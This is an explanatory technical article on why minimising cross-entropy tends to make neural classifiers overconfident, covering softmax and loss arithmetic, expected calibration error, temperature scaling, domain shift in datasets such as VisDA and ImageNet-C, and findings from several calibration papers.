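# Cross-entropy training, overconfidence and bias toward the source domain

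## Classifiers, confidence and domains

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most neural-network classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Language models learn with the same loss. At each step they assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary, and the correct class is the token that comes next. Networks trained this way are known to tend to give their answers too much probability and to be less accurate on data gathered under different conditions from the training data. Some researchers attribute both faults at least partly to the loss.

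### From scores to a loss

For K classes, the network computes K real numbers from an input, z_1 to z_K. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Exponentiation makes every score positive, and division by the total makes them sum to one. Cross-entropy then depends only on the probability of the correct class, y:

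loss = −log p_y

Suppose the classes are car, bus and truck, and an image produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the image shows a car, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.665, or 0.408. If it shows a bus, the loss is 1.408, and if it shows a truck, 2.408. The loss is zero when the correct class has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over many labelled examples.

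Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the division. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the car's probability to 0.867 and lowers the loss to 0.143, although the ranking of the classes stays the same. The loss on an example that the network already classifies correctly can therefore keep falling as its logits grow.

Cross-entropy is also known as the negative log-likelihood. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that, in expectation over the true distribution of the data, this loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Exaggerated probabilities must therefore have some further cause, such as a finite training set that a large network can fit almost perfectly.

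### Confidence and calibration

The confidence of a prediction is the probability the network gives to the class it predicts, which is 0.665 in the example. A network is calibrated if its predictions are correct as often as their confidence implies. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A network is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds the share of its predictions that are correct.

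The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into M groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of all n predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Take 100 predictions in three groups:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
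|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Overall confidence averages 0.81 and overall accuracy is 0.73, so the network is overconfident by 0.08. The two figures differ because the 20 least confident predictions are slightly underconfident, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as error. A high ECE can therefore reflect overconfidence or underconfidence, and the sign of the gaps shows which.

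How the predictions are grouped also affects the result. Guo and colleagues used 15 intervals of equal width. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that a well-trained network puts most of its predictions in the top intervals and leaves the lower ones nearly empty, and prefers groups with equal numbers of predictions. Neither version measures accuracy. A classifier that always gives 0.5 to each of two equally common classes is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish them.

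Confidence is the probability of the top class only. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how spread out the probabilities are across all K classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all classes have equal probability. For three classes with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 0.832, against a maximum of 1.099.

### What temperature scaling does

Much overconfidence is easy to remove after training, at least on familiar data. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, the car's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.506, and the entropy rises to 1.020. The engineer keeps the network's weights fixed and picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in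 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that raising the temperature T never lowers the entropy of a classifier's output for a given input, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits guaranteed to preserve the predicted classes. Preserving the classes is both the method's appeal and its main limit. If a network labels a truck as a car, raising T lowers the probability of "car", but "car" remains the top class at every temperature.

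Temperature scaling is also limited by the held-out examples used to fit the temperature. Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from one distribution. If the data in use come from elsewhere, the fitted temperature may be wrong for them. Penso explains that accuracy is usually higher on the original kind of data, so a temperature fitted there corrects for too little overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro describe the extreme case in which the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, and scaling makes the network more confident instead of less.

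### Source and target domains

The source domain is the data distribution that the labelled training examples come from, and the target domain is the different distribution on which people then use the model. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) give the standard formal definitions in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*. A domain is a space of possible inputs with a probability distribution over them, P(X). A task is a set of labels with the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X). Domain shift is a difference between source and target in these distributions. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different, for instance because of fog or another camera, but the relation between input and label stays the same. Under label shift, the frequency of the classes or the set of classes changes.

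Synthetic images are a convenient source because a computer can render and label any number of them. For *VisDA*, Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) rendered 152,397 images from 1,907 three-dimensional models in 12 classes, including cars, buses, trucks, horses and people. Their target was 55,388 real photographs of the same 12 classes, cropped from an existing collection. AlexNet, an early deep image network, reached 99.92% accuracy on other renderings when they trained it on renderings, but 28.12% on the photographs. It reached about 87% on other photographs when they trained it on photographs instead.

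The last figure shows that this network can classify such photographs well enough, so most of the loss comes from the change of domain. The network had also already been trained on photographs, because its starting weights came from ImageNet, a large collection of real images. But the size of the gap depends on the network and the method. On a second set of photographs, taken from video, the winning team in the accompanying competition started with a stronger network that scored 45.3% without adaptation. They raised this to 92.8% by also training on the target images without their labels. Training on labelled source data and unlabelled target data is called unsupervised domain adaptation.

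A network can be inaccurate without being overconfident, as it would be if it got 28% of the photographs right with an average confidence of 0.28. But the two problems often occur together. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large earlier comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under shift. The VisDA accuracies don't measure confidence, but they matter when fitting a temperature, because a network that is right on 99.92% of held-out renderings is close to Mattei and Loureiro's extreme case.

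### Known and unknown classes

The original VisDA task is closed-set, meaning that every photograph belongs to one of the 12 classes in the training data. In an open-set task, the target also contains classes that have no labelled source examples. Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, made VisDA open-set by keeping six vehicle classes as known (bicycle, bus, car, motorcycle, train and truck). They left the other six classes (aeroplane, horse, knife, person, plant and skateboard) out of the source and treated them as unknown. The network trains on renderings of vehicles and then has to handle photographs of both vehicles and unknown classes such as horses.

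*A Review of Single-Source Deep Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines these settings by the source classes C_S and the target classes C_T. In the closed-set setting, C_S = C_T. In the open-set setting, some classes in C_T are not in C_S. The literature also describes partial adaptation, where the target lacks some of the source classes, as when the photographs show only cars and buses, and universal adaptation, where the relationship between the two sets is not known beforehand. This is usually the case when the target data have no labels.

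An ordinary softmax classifier has no output for "none of these". With six vehicle classes, the probabilities for a photograph of a horse still sum to one, so the largest is at least one sixth. A user can reject inputs with low confidence, but this works only if unknown inputs get low confidence. Another option is to add an outlier class, an extra output for unknown inputs. Saito and colleagues did this, but their network still labelled some photographs of unknown classes as motorcycles. They suggest this is because pictures of motorcycles often include people and share features with people and horses.

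### Two senses of source-domain bias

Researchers use the phrase "biased toward the source" for two things. One concerns features, the properties of an input that the network's decision depends on. VisDA contains renderings of each 3D model from 20 camera angles under four directions of light, about 80 images per model. If images of the same model appear in both the training and test sets, a network can score well on the test renderings by learning the outlines of those particular models, which would be of little help in recognizing a real truck on the street.

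*Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) offers a possible case. It reports that datasets with heavily overlapping classes made better sources than datasets with cleanly separated ones, the opposite of what one might expect. The proposed explanation is that a model can learn cleanly separated classes quickly from a narrow set of dataset-specific features, while overlapping classes require a broader set. This fits the training curves, but it is inferred from how fast the models learned and how well they transferred rather than from measurements of the features.

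In the other sense, bias means that the network wrongly assigns target inputs to source classes, either by choosing some classes far too often or by classifying horses as motorcycles. A network can have one kind of bias without the other. If vehicles were its only outputs, a network that recognised them purely by their true shape, and not by the look of the renderings, would still have to classify a horse as a vehicle. A network that relied heavily on rendering artefacts might spread its mistakes evenly over all classes and so favour none of them.

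### A claim with three links

In *Provably Uncertainty-Guided Universal Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue, as is common in this literature, that differences between domains and supervised training on the source together bias the model toward known classes and make it overconfident on unknown inputs. Applied to cross-entropy, this argument has three steps, each of which needs its own evidence: minimising the loss produces overconfidence; overconfidence goes with reliance on the source domain; and this reliance appears on target data as class-level bias, a systematic tendency to overuse some source classes or to assign unknown inputs to them.

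One can test whether the loss causes overconfidence by changing the loss or the length of training, holding everything else fixed, and comparing confidence with accuracy on held-out data. This test needs only one domain, so a positive result would establish nothing about transfer to another.

The step from overconfidence to reliance on the source is harder to establish, because "goes with" could mean several things. Temperature scaling rules out the simplest causal reading, that high confidence in the output itself makes the network misclassify the truck, because it lowers a finished network's confidence without changing its features or predicted classes. Any causal effect must therefore operate during training, while the weights are still changing. Overconfidence and narrow features might also share a cause, such as a source that is too easy to fit, without either producing the other. Distinguishing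 these possibilities requires experiments that alter confidence during training and then examine which features the network uses, or at least how it performs on the target.

Measuring class-level bias requires comparing how often the network predicts each class on target data with how often that class occurs, and finding what share of unknown inputs it accepts as known. Accuracy per class is not enough. The AlexNet that Peng and colleagues trained on renderings classified 52.2% of the photographed cars and 3.9% of the trucks correctly, but those figures don't show what it called the other trucks or why it missed them. The rendered trucks may resemble real ones less than the rendered cars do. Wang and colleagues themselves list other causes of overconfident errors on unknown inputs, including features that separate the classes poorly and the competition between classes built into the classifier.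 A network can therefore show class-level bias even if the rest of the chain is false.

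## How minimising cross-entropy produces overconfidence

Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a classifier, this calculation begins at the logits.

### A gradient that never reaches zero

Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

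loss = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is just p_k. The first term adds −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. The gradient at the logits is therefore

p_k − 1 for the correct class, and p_k for every other class

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For a car with logits of 2 for car, 1 for bus and 0 for truck, the gradient is −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Gradient descent moves the logits in the opposite direction, so it raises the car logit and lowers the other two.

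The gradient would be zero only if the car had probability exactly 1. But the exponential of any finite number is positive, so the bus and the truck always keep some probability, and separating the logits further always lowers the loss. The gradient shrinks quickly as the logits separate. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) measures this with a margin m, defined as the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the others. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−m)), and the gradient on the correct logit has size 1/(1 + exp(m)). This size is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10.

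### Lowering the loss by scaling alone

Suppose the correct class already has the largest logit, and multiply all the logits by a number c greater than 1. The loss becomes

loss(c) = log(1 + Σ exp(−c(z_y − z_j))), summed over the wrong classes j

When the correct class y has the largest logit, every difference z_y − z_j is positive, so every exponential shrinks as c grows and the loss falls towards zero. The predicted class stays the same because multiplying the logits by a positive c preserves their order. If a wrong class has the largest logit, at least one difference is negative and its exponential grows. For large c, the loss then rises roughly in proportion to c.

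| Logits | Confidence | Loss if the first class is correct | Loss if the second class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 1.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.143 | 2.14 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 3.05 |

Suppose 100 images all receive these logits. If all 100 are cars, the average loss is the third column, and it falls for as long as the logits grow. If 80 are cars and 20 are buses, the average loss falls from 0.608 to 0.543 as the logits grow, then rises to 0.651 because the loss on the misclassified buses keeps increasing. The average loss is lowest at a multiplier of about 1.7, where confidence is 0.83, close to the true 80%. The match isn't exact because one multiplier can't also remove the probability of "truck".

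Both situations apply to a network that classifies all its training images correctly but only 80% of new ones. Going from the second row to the third cuts its training loss by almost two thirds and raises its loss on new images. Its accuracy on new images stays at 80%, but its confidence rises from 0.867 to 0.950.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) connects this to the expected calibration error (ECE). As long as the predicted class stays the same, confidence rises as the gap between the top logit and any other logit widens. A group of overconfident predictions therefore adds more to the ECE if its accuracy doesn't change. The paper presents this as an idealised interpretation, not a guarantee. Real training also changes some predictions, and confidence that rises along with accuracy doesn't worsen calibration.

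### Weights that grow without limit

Scaling can lower the loss, and *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent does lower it this way for linear classifiers. The paper's basic case has two classes and a single logit, w·x, the weighted sum of the input's features. The training data are linearly separable, meaning that at least one weight vector, w*, puts every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary.

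To prove that no finite weights are optimal, we first flip the sign of the inputs in one class, so that a correct classification always means a positive w·x. The gradient of the loss is then a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a negative number. Since w*·x is positive for every example, the inner product of the gradient with w* is negative, so the gradient can't be zero, whatever the current weights are. Yet gradient descent with a small enough step size must drive the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if the weights and every example's margin grow without limit.

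The main theorem gives the rate and the direction. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

and for almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest vector for which w·x is at least 1 on every training example. Its boundary between the classes lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. The reason is the exponential in the loss. An example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−w·x), so as the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary outweigh all the rest and end up determining the direction. (Some researchers also blame this preference for a maximum margin for shortcut learning.)

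Log t grows slowly, from 6.9 after a thousand steps to 13.8 after a million. But the softmax exponentiates the logits, so the probability left for the wrong class falls roughly as 1/t, and so does the training loss. The direction of the weights converges far more slowly, with an error that shrinks only as 1/log t for almost all datasets. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy on new data can keep improving long after the training loss has become tiny. They prove a similar result for several classes with the ordinary softmax.

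On data outside the training set the theorem has an awkward consequence. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss must eventually grow at least as fast as log t, because the logit on that example grows in the wrong direction. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

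| Passes over the training data | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between 400 and 4,000 training passes, the error rate hardly changed, but the validation loss rose by half. The researchers advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop training, because they think its rise "does not actually represent the model getting worse". This advice is reasonable for a user who needs only the label, but the model did get worse for a user who needs the probability, because the extra loss comes from mistakes that the network makes with increasing confidence.

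The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, for instance when only one layer is still learning and the units have stopped switching on and off. The limiting direction also depends on the optimiser. In the paper's test, Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, ended up with a different direction.

### Updates that only scale the logits

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence from networks with several layers. It defines "naïve loss minimization" as a change to the weights that lowers the loss by multiplying the logits for every input by the same number above 1. In a network with *L* layers, no bias terms and the usual piecewise-linear units, multiplying all the weights by *a* multiplies the logits by *a* to the power *L*. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights, which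 moves them further in their current direction, is therefore naïve loss minimization. With bias terms, scaling all the weights no longer multiplies the logits by this factor, but scaling the last layer alone still scales them.

They trained small networks on arithmetic, chiefly adding two numbers modulo 113, using 40% of all pairs as training data. They did not use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the updates pointed in nearly the same direction as the current weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity reached 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions. From then on, much of the effect of gradient descent on those layers was to scale up their weights.

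Prieto and colleagues then modified the optimiser to remove from each gradient the part that points along the current weights. Networks trained this way soon became accurate on the held-out pairs. Under ordinary training, networks without weight decay had memorised the training pairs and failed on the held-out ones, while networks with weight decay had succeeded only after a long delay, a phenomenon known as grokking. In these tasks, then, scaling the logits hindered useful learning and was not a side effect of it. This is only indirect evidence about overconfidence, because the experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, and used small problems that are unusually easy to memorise. LogitNorm, one of the proposed remedies for overconfidence, also prevents logit scaling, by holding the length of the logit vector fixed during training.

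Rounding also limits the growth. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much below one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Beyond a margin of about 16.6, standard code therefore rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient on the correct logit to 0. In the 16-bit format bf16, this happens at a margin of only 5.5. Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss to avoid the rounding and trained small networks on similar arithmetic tasks. The margins kept rising without weight decay, but with it they levelled off near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the Adam optimiser. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, log(1/ε) is 18.4.

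Such margins are uncommon in large-scale training, as Barron and colleagues note, and no practical network reaches the infinite weights of the theory. But a network can be overconfident well short of that limit, because a margin of 5 already means a probability above 0.99.

### The 2017 measurements

When Guo and colleagues published their study in 2017, the accepted view came from a 2005 paper by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana, which had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues measured newer networks on six image datasets and several collections of text. ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100 it was 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and 16.53% for a more accurate 110-layer residual network. Another of their networks had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 and an accuracy of 72%. The two datasets with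 an ECE below 1%, one of house numbers and one of news articles, were also the two easy ones, with test errors of about 2% and 3%.

Guo and colleagues looked for causes by changing one property of a network at a time. ECE grew substantially as they added layers, and also as they widened the layers of a 14-layer network. It was higher with batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network during training, and with less weight decay. Adding weight decay kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Most of this fits the scaling account, because larger networks can fit every training label more easily and weight decay directly opposes the growth of the weights. The role of batch normalisation is less clear, and they say it is difficult to pinpoint how it affects the final predictions. They add that they "cannot claim causality" for any of these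 factors.

Their training curves are more direct evidence. They tracked the test error and test loss of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Cutting the learning rate after 250 passes over the data lowered both. The loss then began to climb, while the error kept falling from 29% to 27%. They argue that once a network classifies almost all training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident, and that this made the network's probabilities worse even as its accuracy improved.

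On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling did as well as a more flexible method that fits a separate multiplier for each class. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 1.26% and the flexible method left 1.32%, with nearly equal multipliers across classes. If the overconfidence had been concentrated in certain classes, separate multipliers should have done better. On these datasets, most of the error apparently lay in the common scale of the logits. This is what one would expect if late training mostly scales the logits up, although other training histories could produce the same result.

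Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tracked calibration while training small image networks on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers. Once a network gets every training example right, its training accuracy is 1, so its training ECE is the average of 1 minus the confidence. They prove that this ECE lies between 1/K times and K − 1 times the average of exp(−margin), where K is the number of classes and the margin here is the correct logit minus the largest other one. Growing margins therefore push the training ECE towards zero. The test ECE didn't reliably fall with it, and in some runs it rose as training went on. The clearest case was Muon, a recent optimiser that produced unusually large training margins. Its training ECE dropped to nearly zero while its test ECE stayed high.

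The overconfidence therefore doesn't show on the training data, because a confidence of 0.999 is appropriate for examples that the network always gets right. It appears only when the network produces logits of the same scale for examples that it sometimes gets wrong.

### The objection from proper scoring rules

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. This seems to contradict the claim that minimising it produces overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that minimising the loss fits a language model to the distribution of the data, which "naturally promotes calibration" as long as the training data represent the task.

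Suppose that images with a certain appearance are cars 70% of the time, buses 20% and trucks 10%. Averaged over these labels, the gradient with respect to each class's logit is the predicted probability of that class minus its true probability. The contributions from the different labels cancel when the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the gradient is zero there. Finite logits can produce these probabilities. The earlier result that the gradient never vanishes applies only to an example with one fixed label.

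A typical training set contains each image once, with one label. If a blurred shape is labelled "car", then 100% of the training images identical to it are labelled "car", even if half of all such shapes in the world are buses. A network flexible enough to treat that image separately gets its lowest training loss by giving "car" a probability as close to 1 as possible. That probability matches the training set but is too high for such shapes in general. Minimising cross-entropy over the full distribution would give the correct probabilities, but training minimises it only over a sample.

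More data would not always be enough either, because the model may be unable to express the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one feature, x, and two equally common classes. In class 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1 between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, the linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The best such curve gives class 1 a probability of about 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the truth is 0.5, and about 0.83 at x = 1.1, where the truth is 1. Even with unlimited data, the model is overconfident just below x = 1 and underconfident just above it. A model that always predicted 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

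Błasiok and colleagues also work out when minimising a proper loss produces calibration for two classes. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output can lower its expected loss. If the true frequency is 0.7 among cases where the prediction is 0.9, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the loss, whereas if every prediction already equals the frequency among the cases that receive it, no replacement can lower it. A predictor can meet this condition without being close to the best possible one.

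The result also has an approximate version, which allows only gentle adjustments of the logit. Let g be the largest reduction in expected cross-entropy from such an adjustment, and let s be a smoothed measure of calibration error. Then 2s² ≤ g ≤ 4s. For example, if no gentle adjustment can lower expected cross-entropy by more than 0.02, then s is at most 0.1.

The condition explains why temperature scaling can reveal miscalibration as well as correct it. If dividing the logits by 2 substantially lowers the loss on fresh data, the network wasn't calibrated. A deep network should be able to learn such an adjustment during training by shrinking its last layer, and Błasiok and colleagues suggest informally that well-trained networks do. But calibration requires the network to be optimal on the expected loss, and training optimises the *training* loss. Earlier image classifiers memorised small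 datasets, so the two losses differed. When the training set is so large that the losses nearly coincide, as when a language model sees most of its text only once, minimising cross-entropy should give good calibration, and Błasiok and colleagues cite newer models for which it apparently does. Their theorems apply to the full distribution and don't address the problem of finite samples.

### Overconfidence without memorisation

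A model can be overconfident even when it can't memorise its training data and can express the true probabilities, as Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) show in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. They study logistic regression on data that a logistic model generated, with normally distributed features and many more examples, n, than features, d. In the limit where n and d grow while d/n approaches a small constant, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every probability between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

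The overconfidence comes from estimation error, which leaves the fitted weights pointing in a slightly wrong direction. As a result, among inputs with the same predicted logit, the true logits vary, and their average is smaller than the prediction. In a hypothetical example, a classifier predicts 0.9, a logit of 2.2, for inputs whose true logits are 1 and 3 equally often. The average true logit is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. But the true probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95, which average only 0.84. The variation lowers the average probability because the S-shaped curve that converts logits to probabilities flattens as it approaches 1, so a low logit reduces the average more than a high one raises it.

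Simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples closely matched the theory, and overconfidence was greater with fewer examples. Bai and colleagues also fitted a linear softmax classifier to 25,000 images from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 features per image. The classifier was overconfident on the true labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a softmax model, for which a linear classifier is the right kind of model.

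Bai and colleagues found a very narrow exception to overconfidence. When they replaced the usual S-shaped curve with a specially built one and used a matching loss, the fitted classifier was slightly underconfident for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. The theorem covers only two-class linear models trained without regularisation, and they expect that penalising large weights would generally reduce the error.

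### How much of the blame belongs to the loss

A clean way to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the fitting is to keep the loss and change only how long training lasts. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically. As in Bai and colleagues' work, a logistic model generates the labels, so some are unavoidably noisy. But here there are at least as many features as examples, which makes the training data separable despite the noise.

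When gradient descent is run to convergence, the weights grow without limit, as Soudry and colleagues proved. The loss on new data then goes to infinity, and the calibration error, defined here as the average squared gap between predicted and true probability, stays above a fixed positive number. With the same data and loss, stopping gradient descent at the right moment gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the sample grows. Wu and colleagues also show that in this setting the calibration error is at most half the amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum. Getting close to the minimum of the *expected* cross-entropy therefore guarantees a small calibration error, and overconfidence comes from continuing to lower the training loss when this no longer lowers the expected loss.

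The stopping point used in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it. Stopping early also resembles penalising large weights. At each step, the weights differ from those that a matching penalty would give by at most 45 degrees in direction and a factor of about 3.4 in length. This similarity may partly explain why weight decay helped in the 2017 experiments.

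Wu and colleagues prove that, for a class of noisy problems, stopping early also needs far fewer examples to reach a low error rate. But in the CIFAR experiments of Guo and colleagues and of Soudry and colleagues, longer training reduced the error. Perhaps the CIFAR labels contain little noise, so memorising them does less harm to accuracy. In any case, the best stopping point for accuracy need not be the best one for calibration.

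The choice of loss still affects calibration. Squared error penalises logits that overshoot their targets, so making them larger doesn't keep lowering the loss. Morosini and colleagues found that networks trained with mean squared error were systematically underconfident. In a separate experiment, they added two terms to cross-entropy that favour margins which survive small changes to the image, keeping the network, optimiser and number of steps fixed in each comparison. Test ECE fell with all four optimisers they tried, from 0.065 to 0.019 with Muon but only from 0.020 to 0.017 with an optimiser whose networks were already well calibrated. Accuracy also rose slightly, so the added terms changed more than confidence.

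Cross-entropy itself has no stopping point. Once a model classifies all its training examples correctly, larger logits always lower the loss, because there are no misclassified examples on which they would raise it. But severe overconfidence comes mostly from fitting that loss to nearly zero on a finite sample. The same loss gives calibrated probabilities when training stops in time or when the sample represents the full distribution well. Bai and colleagues' result shows that some overconfidence remains that neither memorisation nor an unsuitable model explains. It shrinks in proportion to d/n, so ten times as many examples should remove about nine tenths of it.

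## Confidence measured inside and outside the source domain

Guo and colleagues reported widespread overconfidence in 2017. Researchers have since repeated the measurements on newer image classifiers and checked what happens to confidence when the images change.

### Newer classifiers on familiar images

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Matthias Minderer and colleagues at Google, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two of the most accurate families on ImageNet at the time, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were also among the best calibrated. The Vision Transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor the transformer's attention mechanism. Their good calibration went against the earlier impression that more accurate networks tend to be more overconfident. Within most families, however, the larger,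 more accurate networks had slightly higher calibration error.

To find out why the families differed, Minderer and colleagues increased the number of images used to pretrain one convolutional network (that is, to train it first on other data) from 1.3 million to 300 million. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.0185 in both cases. Since neither model size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, they suggested that architecture was a major factor.

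In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six architectures on ImageNet and found that only the three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) were overconfident. The three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which date from 2022 and 2023, were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so rescaling the logits by a single constant removed most of ConvNeXt's calibration error.

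Underconfidence was not limited to one type of architecture, since it appeared in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and in the transformers BEiT and EVA. These three models also differ from the older networks in pretraining, in how their developers altered the training images, and in the penalties used during training. Hekler and colleagues did not vary these factors separately.

Two papers from November 2026 suggest that the training recipe affects a model's confidence. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, Asare (2026) trained six architectures on brain scans with a single recipe. It included label smoothing, which softens the training labels and can itself cause underconfidence. The fitted temperatures all lay between 0.58 and 0.68. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, so all six architectures were underconfident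 on the validation images.

*Model Annealing* (2026) compares plain cross-entropy training with a schedule that repeatedly raises the learning rate and reuses earlier versions of the network. Across ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, the ECE was on average 18.7 percentage points higher with plain cross-entropy. The test loss was also 1.58 higher, but temperature scaling reduced this gap to 0.16, so here too the main problem was the scale of the logits. Architectures that had looked well calibrated or underconfident in the earlier comparisons were badly miscalibrated under this paper's plain cross-entropy recipe.

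### What a change of data does

Hekler and colleagues next tested their six networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as fog, blur and compression, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity, giving 95 altered datasets. As the damage increased, all six networks became less accurate. ECE rose steadily for the older networks but fell for the newer ones.

Both trends occurred because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. If fog lowers a network's accuracy from 86% to 70% and its average confidence from 77% to 68%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, although confidence has risen by 7 points relative to accuracy. The same changes would make an initially overconfident network 7 points more overconfident. ECE therefore fell because the shift toward overconfidence partly cancelled the initial underconfidence.

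Photographs with no artificial damage gave similar results. ImageNet-V2 is a later set of 10,000 pictures collected by the original ImageNet procedure. The ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on this set, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The older networks were much worse calibrated on these, while the ECE of the newer ones hardly changed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ResNet, which was bound to do badly on photographs selected this way. Across all these tests, confidence rose relative to accuracy in every architecture, but by much less in the newer ones, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift.

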